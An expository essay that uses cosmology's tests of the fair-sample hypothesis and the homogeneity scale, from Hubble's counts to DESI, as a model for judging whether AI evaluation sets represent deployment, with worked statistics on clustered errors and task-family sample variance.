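# Testing whether AI evaluation sets are a fair sample of deployment, with cosmology's tests of uniformity as the model

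## The assumption that what we can see is like the rest

A fair sample is a part whose statistics match those of the whole, within a stated tolerance and for a stated quantity. Cosmologists can see only part of the universe, so they rely on the assumption that it is a fair sample when they draw conclusions about the rest. People who test AI systems rely on a similar assumption when they try a system on a collection of tasks before release and hope it will behave in much the same way with real users. Cosmologists have spent about a century working out what their assumption means and how to check it, so their methods are a useful model for the AI case.

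### The cosmological principle

The cosmologists' assumption, called the cosmological principle, is that the universe is homogeneous and isotropic on large enough scales. It is homogeneous if its statistical properties are the same at every place, and isotropic if they look the same in every direction from one place. Papaioannou (2024), in *Circularities in the empirical grounding of the cosmological principle*, explains both properties in terms of what observers could notice. In a homogeneous universe, two observers in different places could not tell from their observations which of them was where. In an isotropic universe, an observer who turned around would see nothing to distinguish the new direction from the old one.

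Neither property guarantees the other. Papaioannou gives the example of a field that has the same strength and direction everywhere in space. It is homogeneous, but any observer can find which way it points. Conversely, if matter lay in concentric shells, some denser than others, an observer at the exact centre would see the same thing in every direction, but the universe would not be homogeneous.

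The principle applies only "on large enough scales" because matter is lumpy on smaller ones. Stars sit in galaxies, galaxies gather in clusters, and large voids lie between the clusters. Even large regions need only be statistically alike. If we count the galaxies in many large boxes, neither the average count nor the scatter around it should depend on where the boxes are. *Large-scale surveys and cosmic structure* compares this to two people tossing fair coins, who will get different sequences of heads and tails though the odds are the same for both.

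The statistician Jerzy Neyman stated this principle in 1962, when he proposed that the universe is "a single realization of a stochastic process". He meant that a random process produced the universe, with the same odds at every place. Peebles (2024), in *Status of the ΛCDM theory*, quotes the line with approval and wishes only that Neyman had included directions as well as places. Peebles also points out that, in the standard theory, small departures from uniformity continue up to the largest scales anyone can probe. Unevenness at those scales therefore refutes the principle only if it is larger than the theory allows.

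### One universe and one place to see it from

The observable universe is the part of the universe from which light has had time to reach Earth. It is finite because light travels at a finite speed and the expansion began a finite time ago. We have no data from beyond it.

That limit matters more because cosmological theories cannot predict exactly where a galaxy will form. *Statistical methods in cosmology* (Verde, 2009) explains that cosmologists can derive only average properties from their theories, and have a single outcome to compare with those averages. They cannot rerun the universe the way a physicist testing a theory about dice can roll the dice again.

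Verde uses a large batch of urns to illustrate the problem. Half the balls in the batch are red and half are blue, but each urn holds an odd number of balls, so no single urn can be split evenly. Someone who draws from one urn learns about that urn and has to guess how far it differs from the batch. In cosmology, our universe is the one urn, and the batch is an imaginary set of all the universes that the same physics could have produced.

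Cosmologists can observe only one universe, so they treat widely separated regions of it as if they were separate universes. This works if the regions are independent outcomes of the same physical process and the observable universe contains enough of them to represent the whole range of outcomes. Cosmologists call these two conditions together the fair-sample hypothesis.

The second condition concerns the number of regions, however many galaxies each contains. If astronomers catalogue a million galaxies in one region that happens to be unusually dense, a million more from the same region will make their estimate of the universe's average density more precise but still too high. The uncertainty that comes from having few independent regions is sample variance, which cosmologists usually call cosmic variance. Only more regions will reduce it.

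### How a convenient assumption became a testable one

Albert Einstein introduced the assumption in 1917, in the first paper to apply general relativity to the universe as a whole. In that theory, matter determines the geometry of space, so the real, uneven distribution of matter would make the geometry too complicated to work with. Einstein therefore treated matter as spread evenly over enormous distances. He compared this to how geodesists approximate the Earth's shape with a smooth ellipsoid, although its surface is complicated in detail.

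Einstein had little evidence for his assumption that the universe is uniform. Most astronomers at the time thought that the universe was not much bigger than the Milky Way. O'Raifeartaigh, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2017), in *Einstein's 1917 Static Model of the Universe*, conclude that he knew the assumption clashed with the view from Earth. They also conclude that simplicity was undoubtedly one of his reasons for making it, because a uniform universe makes the equations far easier to solve. *Issues for the Next Generation of Galaxy Surveys*, an earlier paper by Peebles, reports that there is hardly any sign in the published literature that Einstein knew what astronomers had observed about the distribution of matter.

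The evidence began to arrive in the 1930s. Edwin Hubble's telescopes on Mount Wilson could photograph only a small piece of sky at a time, so he took a sample. According to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *14.2 The Cosmological Principle*, he photographed 1,283 areas and counted about the same number of galaxies in each. In 1934 he concluded that on the grand scale "the tendency to cluster averages out".

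In the same decade, the British physicist Edward Arthur Milne gave the assumption its name. *A Conceptual Tour About the Standard Cosmological Model* dates the name to 1933, but O'Raifeartaigh and colleagues date it to 1935, noting that in 1933 Milne was writing of an "extended principle of relativity". Milne regarded the principle as an axiom, an untested starting point from which to deduce a cosmology.

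In 1952 the statisticians Neyman and Elizabeth Scott began to model galaxies as points scattered through space by a random process, with the same odds everywhere. Peebles (2001), in *The Galaxy and Mass N-Point Correlation Functions*, believes they were the first to express Einstein's assumption this way. Once the assumption has that form, a catalogue of galaxies can contradict it.

Peebles also recalls that one such test began in 1966, when the astronomer Sydney van den Bergh asked him whether George Abell's catalogue of rich galaxy clusters, then the deepest large sample with good distance estimates, showed any approach to uniformity. The catalogue was very patchy. The patches might have been parts of still larger structures that extended beyond the catalogue, in which case it was not a fair sample. Or they might not have been real, because dust can hide distant objects in some directions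 and leave them visible in others.

Peebles and his colleague Hauser tested both explanations by comparing clustering at different depths. If clumps have a typical physical size, they cover a smaller angle on the sky when they are farther away, and more unrelated clumps overlap along each line of sight. The pattern should therefore become finer and fainter with depth, by a calculable amount. Dust in the Milky Way would instead leave a pattern of the same angular size at every depth, and structures that kept growing with scale would not produce the predicted change either. In 1973 they reported that Abell's clusters matched the prediction, and later work found the same for several catalogues of galaxies. This is good evidence that what we can see is like the rest, but it rules out only two specific ways it could be unrepresentative.

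The fair-sample hypothesis is usually stated in one of two forms, both from Peebles's 1980 textbook. Watts and Coles quote both in *Statistical Cosmology with Quadratic Density Fields* and point out that they are not equivalent. The weaker form is that the universe is statistically homogeneous and isotropic. The stronger form adds that samples from well-separated places are uncorrelated, so that they amount to many independent trials.

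An artificial example shows how the two forms differ. If a single coin toss made every region of the universe dense on heads and sparse on tails, the odds would be the same everywhere, so the weaker form would hold. But someone who surveyed a thousand regions would still have seen the result of only one toss. Practical work depends on the stronger form.

Many cosmologists express the idea using a related concept, ergodicity, which means that averages over space in one universe equal averages over all possible universes. *Aspects of gravitational clustering and structure formation in the Universe* (2026) defines a fair sample this way. Watts and Coles would drop the word because strict ergodicity concerns averages over an infinite volume, whereas real surveys cover finite patches.

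### Surveys, redshifts and megaparsecs

Early catalogues mostly gave galaxies' brightness and positions on the sky. A modern galaxy survey, a systematic catalogue of the galaxies in a chosen part of the sky, usually adds a redshift for each one. The expansion of the universe stretches light as it travels, and redshift is the fractional increase in wavelength. A redshift of 0.1 means that the light arrives with a wavelength 10 percent longer than when it was emitted. More distant galaxies have higher redshifts, so astronomers can convert redshifts into distances and map the galaxies in three dimensions.

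The usual unit of distance on such a map is the megaparsec (Mpc), about 3.26 million light years. The Andromeda galaxy, the nearest large neighbour of the Milky Way, is a little under 1 Mpc away. For fairly nearby galaxies, distance is recession speed divided by Hubble's constant, the present rate of expansion. (For remote galaxies the conversion also needs a model of how the expansion has changed over time.)

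Astronomers disagree on the value of Hubble's constant, and Peebles puts the gap between the results of two main ways of measuring it at 5 to 10 percent. Cosmologists therefore write the constant as 100*h* kilometres per second per megaparsec (Mpc), where *h* is near 0.7, and leave *h* in their distances so that their maps don't depend on the disputed value. A galaxy that recedes at 7,000 kilometres per second is then 7,000 / (100*h*), or 70 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, away, which is 100 Mpc if *h* is 0.7. *Large-Scale Galaxy Bias* (2016) gives about 80 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, or some 114 Mpc for the same *h*, as the scale above which observations support the fair-sample hypothesis.

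### Why the view from one place is not enough

Astronomers make even their best maps from one place. The evidence for isotropy from there is excellent. The cosmic microwave background, the heat radiation left over from the early universe, has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, once astronomers subtract the effect of Earth's own motion. Counts of very distant objects are also close to isotropic. But an observer at the centre of the onion would see the same thing. According to Peebles (2000), either we are near a centre of spherical symmetry or the universe is close to homogeneous.

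Cosmologists choose the second option by adding the Copernican principle, the premise that Earth does not occupy a special place in the universe. Under this premise, if the universe looks isotropic from here, it looks isotropic from everywhere. An observer halfway between any two points would then see the same density at equal distances in both directions, so the two points have equal density. Because this holds for any two points, the universe is homogeneous. *An Introduction into the Theory of Cosmological Structure Formation* (2012) notes that isotropy around three different observers is enough to establish homogeneity, so the argument does not need the full premise. Astronomers still need some premise of this kind, because they can observe from only one position.

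We need the premise because we cannot observe homogeneity directly, as Maartens (2011) explains in *Is the Universe homogeneous?*. Light takes time to arrive, so when we look farther away, we also look further into the past. If galaxies appear to thin out with distance, there may be fewer of them far away, or there may have been fewer of them everywhere at that earlier time. Direct observation cannot separate the two explanations, because we see each distance at only one point in the past.

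The Copernican principle is weaker than the cosmological principle in one respect. *Dark energy, gravitation and the Copernican principle* (2009) points out that it yields homogeneity only for the observable universe, whereas the cosmological principle also covers regions nobody will ever observe.

The assumption is also slightly false if read too literally. Observers live in a galaxy, and galaxies cluster, so their surroundings are denser on average than those of a random point in space. *The ergodicity bias in the observed galaxy distribution* (2010) calculates how much this distorts survey statistics. The effect is negligible in most cases but can need correcting in surveys of nearby galaxies. Simply being an observer can make someone's position unusual, and sometimes we can calculate how much that matters.

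### From a test score to behaviour in use

An evaluation set is a collection of tasks or prompts that people use to test an AI system. A benchmark is an evaluation set that people publish and use to compare systems. Deployment is the system's use by real people after release, along with the tools, instructions and safeguards around the model.

Suppose a developer runs a system on 1,000 test prompts, finds 20 bad answers and expects a failure rate of about 2 percent in deployment. Like a cosmologist, the developer is reasoning from what has been observed to what has not. The claim is again statistical, since nobody expects users to type the exact test prompts. The number of independent pieces of evidence again matters more than the raw count. If all 1,000 prompts are variations on a few templates, they are weak evidence about deployment, just as a million galaxies from one region are weak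 evidence about the rest of the universe. The developer also needs a premise like the Copernican principle, that the test is not a special setting in which the system behaves unusually well or badly.

The main difference is that designers choose the contents of an evaluation set, whereas nobody chose the contents of the visible universe. A cosmologist can reasonably start by assuming that our region is typical and then look for signs that it isn't. An evaluator can't assume this about an evaluation set, because the designers may have had good reasons to make it atypical, such as filling it with difficult requests because easy ones reveal little.

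A system might fail on 10 percent of difficult requests and 1 percent of easy ones. On an evaluation set with equal numbers of each, it would fail 5.5 percent of the time. If only one in twenty real requests is difficult, it would fail about 1.5 percent of the time in use. The measured failure rate would then be nearly four times the real one, even though every answer was graded accurately and the system behaved the same way in both settings.

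## Stating what the evaluation set is supposed to represent

In the example of easy and difficult requests, we could work out the real failure rate only because we assumed that one in twenty real requests is difficult. Developers who call an evaluation set "representative" often don't say whose requests it represents, or how closely. Testing the claim requires specifying the population, the quantity, the tolerance and the period.

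### What a testable claim contains

The population is all the cases the claim is about. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that it has to be defined by a rule for which cases count, because a label like "legal tasks" can cover very different things. In Reynolds's example, employment lawyers in Ontario are considering using an AI product to draft research memos. The underlying model scores highly on a benchmark that supplies the materials for answering each legal question. The lawyers' requests come without materials, so the product has to search a database for the current law, which the benchmark doesn't test. Reynolds's rule admits a request only if it is in English, concerns Ontario law, gives the relevant dates and facts, and asks either whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice is reasonable. Two people applying this rule to the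 same requests would select nearly the same ones.

Such a rule is harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that developers make these systems open-ended on purpose, which makes it hard to say precisely what an evaluation should measure. But the rule can specify where requests arrive and leave their subject open. For example, "every conversation that an adult starts in our app in March" is a clear population, even though nobody can list its topics in advance.

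The quantity is the number that the set should estimate accurately. An evaluation set might match real requests in length but not in difficulty, in which case it could predict computing costs well and failure rates badly. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow the term "estimand" from clinical trials for a full description of the number a study is trying to estimate, including the population, how evaluators obtain and handle the data, what they measure on each case, and how they combine the measurements, such as by averaging. Evaluators should also make clear which system the number describes. As Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains, users interact with a whole application, which may include filters, tools and a document search, so a good score for the model alone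 doesn't guarantee that the application works.

The tolerance is how far off the set can be before we stop calling it representative. No set matches its population exactly, so without a tolerance the verdict depends mostly on the size of the comparison, since a huge one will detect some difference and a tiny one will usually miss it. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) deals with a similar problem in judging methods that estimate a model's performance from a few labelled examples, and its framework lets users specify how much error they can accept. The right tolerance depends on the decision. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters if a chatbot gives unhelpful answers 5 percent of the time, but it is far too large if the chatbot gives dangerous ones 0.1 percent of the time.

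The period matters because users change what they ask and developers change the system. Reynolds counts the system's version as part of the period, and suggests either checking the claim on later cases or deciding beforehand which changes will require a new test.

A complete claim might be: "In conversations that adults start in our app between January and June, version 3 of the assistant will break our medical-advice policy at a rate within 0.5 percentage points of its rate on the evaluation set." A sample of those conversations could show that the claim is wrong.

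Cosmologists make similar choices when they say which statistic should be uniform, on what scale and how closely. But they all study the same population, the universe, while two companies that deploy the same model have different users. The same evaluation set could therefore be a fair sample of one company's deployment and a poor sample of the other's.

### These questions, similar questions and real use

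Even a plain accuracy score can refer to more than one population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

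Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have nearly the same value but very different uncertainty. A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of benchmark accuracy. Enough runs would make that estimate precise, but generalized accuracy would remain uncertain because another set of similar questions might have been easier or harder for the model.

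Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, includes results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The error bars are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For these pairs, we can be confident that one model is better at these particular questions, but not that it would score higher on a new set.

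Neither number measures accuracy in deployment. The "similar questions" in generalized accuracy are similar to the benchmark's questions, which may not resemble what users ask. If a benchmark consists of exam questions, its generalized accuracy is accuracy on more exam questions. Users may bring a different mix of tasks, and the system may do better or worse on the same kind of task when a real person is involved.

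*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses a medical case in which language models scored 95 percent in evaluation and 34 percent in deployment. The paper traces the gap to four false assumptions. Two concerned the task and held that the test reproduced the conditions of use. The other two concerned the outcome and held that the score measured what the decision-makers cared about. Adding more exam-style questions would have made the 95 percent figure more precise without bringing it closer to the deployment score.

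### The larger population behind an error bar

Generalized accuracy requires a population of questions that nobody has seen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks readers to suppose that an evaluation's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, hypothetical "super-population". The score on the actual questions then estimates the average score over the super-population, and we can use ordinary statistics to calculate how precise that estimate is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states the usual assumption that each item is an independent draw from the same fixed but unknown distribution.

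Treating an evaluation set as a sample from a defined distribution is usually a convenient fiction. Designers write questions or collect them from exams and websites, then discard some. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, is unusually frank about this. In a January post on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) says that the distribution behind its tasks is "not super well-defined", and that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years.

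The fiction is still useful if we read the error bar correctly. It shows roughly how much the score would change if the same designers made another set in the same way, but it doesn't measure how far their way of making sets is from real use.

Even under this assumption, evaluators can get the error bar wrong by treating related questions as independent. Suppose a system answers 80 percent of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

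√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Now suppose the questions come in 50 groups of 10, such as ten questions about each of 50 texts. A system that misunderstands a text will tend to get several of its questions wrong. Suppose the correlation between results within a group is 0.3, where 0 means the results are unrelated and 1 means the system gets all ten right or all ten wrong. Survey statisticians correct for this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where ρ is the correlation and *n* is the size of each group. In this example the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7. The variance is 3.7 times as large, so the standard error grows by the square root of 3.7, from 1.8 to 3.4 points, and the 500 questions give an estimate about as precise as 135 independent questions would.

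Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this effect from how much the scores within each group rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, about three times the naive error of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two differed by only 10 percent. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, below which the method tends to underestimate the error.

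### Sample variance in task families

Groups can be much broader than questions about one text. A task family, for example, is a set of similar tasks, such as fixing bugs in web code or summarising contracts. A system may be good at one family and poor at another, so if an evaluation set covers only a few families, the system's score depends heavily on which ones the designers happened to include.

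Suppose a system's true scores vary between families with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the families in the set are a random sample of all the families that matter. Even if we knew the system's exact score on every included family, the average over *k* families would have a standard error of 15/√*k* points. To bring that down to 2 points, we need at least (15/2)² = 56.25 families, so 57, however many questions each one has. With 20 families, the standard error can't fall below about 3.4 points.

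This is sample variance, as with the million galaxies from one region. Unlike the cosmologist, who can't make more universe to sample, the evaluator can write tasks in new families.

In practice each family has a limited number of questions, which adds some error of its own. If the system's average score is 80 percent and questions within a family are otherwise independent, a standard error of 2 points requires the following:

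| Questions per family | Families needed | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 91 | 910 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Unlimited | 57 | Unlimited |

400 questions from 400 different families are as informative as 6,000 questions from 60 families. Writing a hundred questions in one family may be easier than thinking of a new family, which is one reason evaluation sets end up with many similar questions.

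METR's work shows how large sample variance can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. In March, METR (2026) reported that its suite had about 230 tasks from about 80 families. To calculate error bars, METR repeatedly samples families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and measures how much the estimate changes. The range is often a factor of two in each direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. The main reason was the model's high scores on one group of five tasks.

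### Estimating, ranking and searching for failures

The purpose of an evaluation set determines how much it matters whether the set is a fair sample of deployment. People use evaluation sets to estimate a rate, rank models, and search for failures.

Anyone who wants to estimate a rate needs a fair sample outright. If the mix of requests is wrong, a larger set with the same mix will not help. (Evaluators can sometimes correct for a known fault, but then they need to know the real mix.)

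An evaluation set can be less representative if it is only used to rank models. If it lowers every model's score by the same amount, the order doesn't change. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question, because models tend to fail the same questions and much of the chance error then cancels out. But an unrepresentative set can still give the wrong order if models have different strengths. Binette and Reiter give an example in which two small models from 2023 were tested on following formatting instructions. Llama 2 succeeded on 88 percent of easy questions and 36 percent of hard ones, and Mistral on 80 and 45 percent. On these figures, Llama 2 is better overall if fewer than 47 percent of questions are hard, and Mistral is better if more are. If 40 percent of users' requests are hard, a set with 10 percent hard questions would therefore still pick the right model, but it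 would overstate how well both models would do.

Sample variance affects rankings too. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied rankings of AI agents, in which a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences between scores reflect only lasting differences in performance. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, because a different scaffold could favour a different model. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most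 about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They also warn that a reliable ranking doesn't imply reliable scores, which were substantially less reliable on every benchmark.

A stress test, which searches for failures, should use the cases most likely to cause trouble rather than a fair sample. If a system fails once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, testers who want to see and fix the failure would waste nearly all their time on a representative set. The failures a stress test finds are real, but the share of its cases that fail is not an estimate of how often users will encounter a failure.

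OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, lists evaluations with "challenging prompts" and "representative prompts" under separate headings. OpenAI built the challenging set from difficult examples of real use, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Choosing cases this way can also distort comparisons between old and new models. If the designers pick cases because the old model failed on them, a new model that is no better overall may still score higher, because some of its failures will be on cases that the set leaves out.

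## Measuring the scale at which the universe becomes uniform

Cosmologists claim that the universe is uniform only on large enough scales, so to test the claim they have to decide how large those scales are. They usually do this by counting galaxies. If galaxies were spread evenly, a sphere with twice the radius would hold eight times as many, because it has eight times the volume. Real galaxies cluster, so the number of neighbours around a typical galaxy at first grows more slowly than the volume of the sphere, then approaches the same rate as the sphere gets bigger. The homogeneity scale is the radius beyond which the count grows in proportion to volume to within a set tolerance, usually 1 percent.

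### Counting neighbours in spheres

The test starts from a three-dimensional map of galaxies. Astronomers centre a sphere of radius *r* on each galaxy, count the other galaxies inside it, and repeat this for larger and larger radii.

The raw counts would be misleading because some spheres extend past the edge of the survey and telescopes miss many faint galaxies, especially distant ones. Astronomers correct for both problems with a random catalogue, a set of artificial, unclustered points with the same boundaries and selection function as the survey. The selection function is the chance that a galaxy of a given kind ends up in the sample. If the survey includes fewer galaxies at great distances, the random catalogue has fewer points there too.

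Suppose an even scatter would put 50 galaxies in a full sphere of some radius, but only 60 percent of the sphere around a particular galaxy lies inside the survey. The random catalogue then gives an expected count of 30. If the galaxy actually has 36 neighbours, its scaled count is 36/30 = 1.2, so its surroundings are 20 percent denser than an even scatter. Without the correction, we would have compared 36 with 50 and concluded that the galaxy was in a sparse region.

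The average of these ratios over all the galaxies is the mean scaled count, *N*(*r*). It is well above 1 in small spheres, because galaxies tend to have close neighbours, and it approaches 1 in large ones. (Critics object that comparing the data with a uniform catalogue assumes the uniformity in question.)

### From counts to a dimension

Defining the homogeneity scale as the radius at which *N*(*r*) falls to 1.01 can give the wrong scale, because the random catalogue has the average density of the survey, which may not be the average density of the universe. If the survey covers a region 3 percent denser than the universe, every expected count is 3 percent too high, so *N*(*r*) is about 3 percent too low and falls to 1.01 at too small a radius.

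Cosmologists therefore prefer the correlation dimension, which depends on how *N* changes with *r*:

*D*₂(*r*) = 3 + d ln *N* / d ln *r*

The last term is roughly the percentage by which *N* changes when *r* grows by 1 percent. If every value of *N* is 3 percent too low, the percentage changes stay the same, so the error drops out. Dividing by the random catalogue removed the growth in volume, and adding 3 restores it. *D*₂ is 3 for galaxies scattered evenly in space. It would be 2 if they all lay evenly on a flat sheet, and 1 if they lay along a line.

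Howlett, Giani and colleagues (*The scale of homogeneity in DESI Data Release 1*, 2026) recommend using *D*₂ to find the homogeneity scale but advise looking at *N*(*r*) as well. They note that if counts grew as *r*³ ln(1 + *r*), *D*₂ would approach 3 even though the scaled count kept rising without limit.

*D*₂ is closely related to the most common measure of clustering, the two-point correlation function ξ(*r*). This is the fractional excess of galaxies at distance *r* from a typical galaxy, compared with an even scatter. If ξ is 0.5 at some distance, a galaxy has 50 percent more neighbours at that distance than it would by chance. If we write ξ̄(*r*) for the average of ξ over the whole sphere of radius *r*, then *N*(*r*) = 1 + ξ̄(*r*), and

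*D*₂(*r*) = 3 (1 + ξ) / (1 + ξ̄)

We can see why by enlarging the sphere slightly. The galaxies we gain are in a thin shell at the surface, where the density is 1 + ξ times the average. The galaxies we already had are inside, where the density is 1 + ξ̄ times the average. If the two densities are equal, the count grows as fast as the volume and *D*₂ is 3. If the surface is sparser than the inside, the count grows more slowly.

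### A worked example

On small scales, observed clustering is close to a power law, ξ = (*r*₀/*r*)^γ. Scrimgeour, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *The WiggleZ Dark Energy Survey*, give typical values of about 5 *h*⁻¹ Mpc for *r*₀ and 1.8 for γ. Suppose this law held at every distance. Averaging it over a sphere gives ξ̄ = 3ξ/(3 − 1.8) = 2.5ξ, so we can calculate everything from ξ:

| Radius (*h*⁻¹ Mpc) | ξ | *N* | *D*₂ |
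|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 0.082 | 1.21 | 2.69 |
| 40 | 0.024 | 1.06 | 2.90 |
| 80 | 0.0068 | 1.017 | 2.97 |
| 160 | 0.0020 | 1.005 | 2.99 |

The 1 percent tolerance corresponds to *D*₂ = 2.97. Setting 3(1 + ξ)/(1 + 2.5ξ) equal to 2.97 gives ξ = 0.0068. The power law reaches that value at *r* = 80 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, or about 370 million light years if *h* is 0.7.

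A pure power law is a simplification, because the observed correlation function departs from it beyond about 20 *h*⁻¹ Mpc. The function also has a small bump at around 105 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, where sound waves in the hot early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs. The example still shows that the universe changes gradually from clumpy to smooth with increasing scale, and no row of the table marks a boundary between the two.

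In a fractal, clusters gather into larger clusters, which gather into still larger ones, and the pattern looks the same at every magnification. If the fractal's dimension is 2, doubling the radius always multiplies the count by four instead of eight, so *D*₂ is 2 at every radius and never reaches 2.97. The average density within the sphere halves each time the radius doubles, so the measured density would keep falling as surveys got larger and never settle on a value for the universe. Scrimgeour and colleagues stress this point because much of cosmology relies on measuring departures from a mean density, which a fractal doesn't have.

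### Why 1 percent

The 2.97 threshold is a convention. In the worked example, a tolerance of 10 percent would put the homogeneity scale at 20 *h*⁻¹ Mpc and a tolerance of 0.1 percent would put it at 290 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, and both would describe the same clustering as correctly as the scale given by 2.97.

No tolerance is uniquely right, because in the standard theory small departures from uniformity continue at every scale. The theory attributes them to inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion at the beginning of the universe. Aparicio Resco and Teppa Pannia (2026), in *The Cosmological Correlation Dimension Beyond the Linear Regime*, therefore describe *D*₂ as approaching 3 asymptotically, getting ever closer without reaching it. They call 2.97 "not arbitrary" because it is 1 percent below 3, but the 1 percent is itself a choice.

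Scrimgeour and colleagues, who introduced the fixed threshold, call it arbitrary. They chose 1 percent because it was about as close to uniformity as they could measure with their noisy data. Earlier researchers often defined the homogeneity scale as the distance at which their data became indistinguishable from uniformity, within the error bars. A larger survey has smaller errors and can detect fainter clustering, so that definition tends to give it a larger homogeneity scale, even if the universe is the same. A fixed threshold lets astronomers compare surveys of different sizes with one another and with theory.

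A more principled alternative is to set the threshold where the remaining clustering becomes smaller than the unavoidable statistical scatter. *Fractal properties of the cosmic web* (2026) cites a calculation that puts this distance at about 260 *h*⁻¹ Mpc in the standard model. But Scrimgeour and colleagues point out that the scatter in a real survey also depends on the survey's shape and selection function, which the calculation ignores, so the definition is hard to apply to data. A homogeneity scale therefore means little unless we know the threshold used to define it.

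### Measurements from 2005 to 2017

In 2005, Hogg, Eisenstein and colleagues applied the counting test to the Sloan Digital Sky Survey in *Cosmic homogeneity demonstrated with luminous red galaxies*. They had 55,000 luminous red galaxies, which are bright enough to see at great distances, but they centred spheres only on the 3,658 whose surroundings the survey had covered almost completely out to 100 *h*⁻¹ Mpc. Using so few centres wasted a lot of data, but the result barely depended on corrections for missing regions. Out to about 20 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, the counts grew roughly as *r*², as they would in a fractal of dimension 2. Beyond about 70 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, they grew as *r*³.

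That pattern helps explain an old disagreement. Some astronomers had analysed smaller surveys, found a dimension of about 2 and argued that the universe was a fractal. Hogg and colleagues saw no conflict between those results and their own, because the most reliable earlier measurements came from much smaller scales, where their own data also gave about 2.

In 2012, Scrimgeour and colleagues analysed the WiggleZ survey, which had over 200,000 galaxies and reached much farther back in time. They measured homogeneity scales of 70 to 81 *h*⁻¹ Mpc in four redshift ranges. They also excluded fractals with a dimension below 2.97 on scales from about 80 to 300 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, with more than 99.99 percent confidence. WiggleZ observed blue, star-forming galaxies instead of red ones, so the change to nearly uniform counts was not limited to one type of galaxy.

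*Exploring cosmic homogeneity with the BOSS DR12 galaxy sample* (Ntelis, Hamilton and colleagues, 2017) used nearly a million galaxies to estimate the homogeneity scale of all matter, most of which is dark matter. The result was 63.3 ± 0.7 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, where the standard model predicted 62.0. Beyond 300 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, the measured *D*₂ was indistinguishable from 3.

### What DESI found

The most precise measurements so far come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which sits on a telescope at Kitt Peak in Arizona and can record the spectra of 5,000 objects at once. In October 2026, Howlett and colleagues published an analysis of nearly 5 million galaxies and quasars (the extremely bright centres of some distant galaxies) from DESI's first data release.

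The researchers divided the objects into six samples by type and redshift, and analysed the sky north and south of the Milky Way separately. They fitted a smooth curve to *D*₂ in each case and found where it crossed 2.97. To learn what the standard model predicts for such a survey, they applied the same procedure to mock catalogues, which are simulated surveys drawn from a model universe. These imitated DESI's boundaries and even the way its robots assign optical fibres to galaxies. The table gives the results in *h*⁻¹ Mpc, with the northern value before the southern one:

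| Sample | Redshift | Observed | Simulated | Matter (north) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright nearby galaxies | 0.1–0.4 | 136 / 127 | 130 / 137 | 68 |
| Luminous red galaxies | 0.4–0.6 | 132 / 136 | 131 / 133 | 61 |
| Luminous red galaxies | 0.6–0.8 | 134 / 142 | 130 / 134 | 56 |
| Luminous red galaxies | 0.8–1.1 | 133 / 132 | 133 / 139 | 51 |
| Emission-line galaxies | 1.1–1.6 | 94 / 105 | 95 / 105 | 43 |
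| Quasars | 0.8–2.1 | 141 / 142 | 141 / 145 | 40 |

Every sample crosses the threshold, and all twelve observed values agree with the simulated ones to within 1.3 standard errors. A second method, which fits a curve derived from the standard model, widens the range of observed values slightly, to 94–143 *h*⁻¹ Mpc. It also gives larger discrepancies, of about 2.5 standard errors each, for southern quasars and the most distant southern red galaxies. In both cases the real objects become uniform at a shorter distance than the simulated ones, so neither discrepancy is evidence against the cosmological principle.

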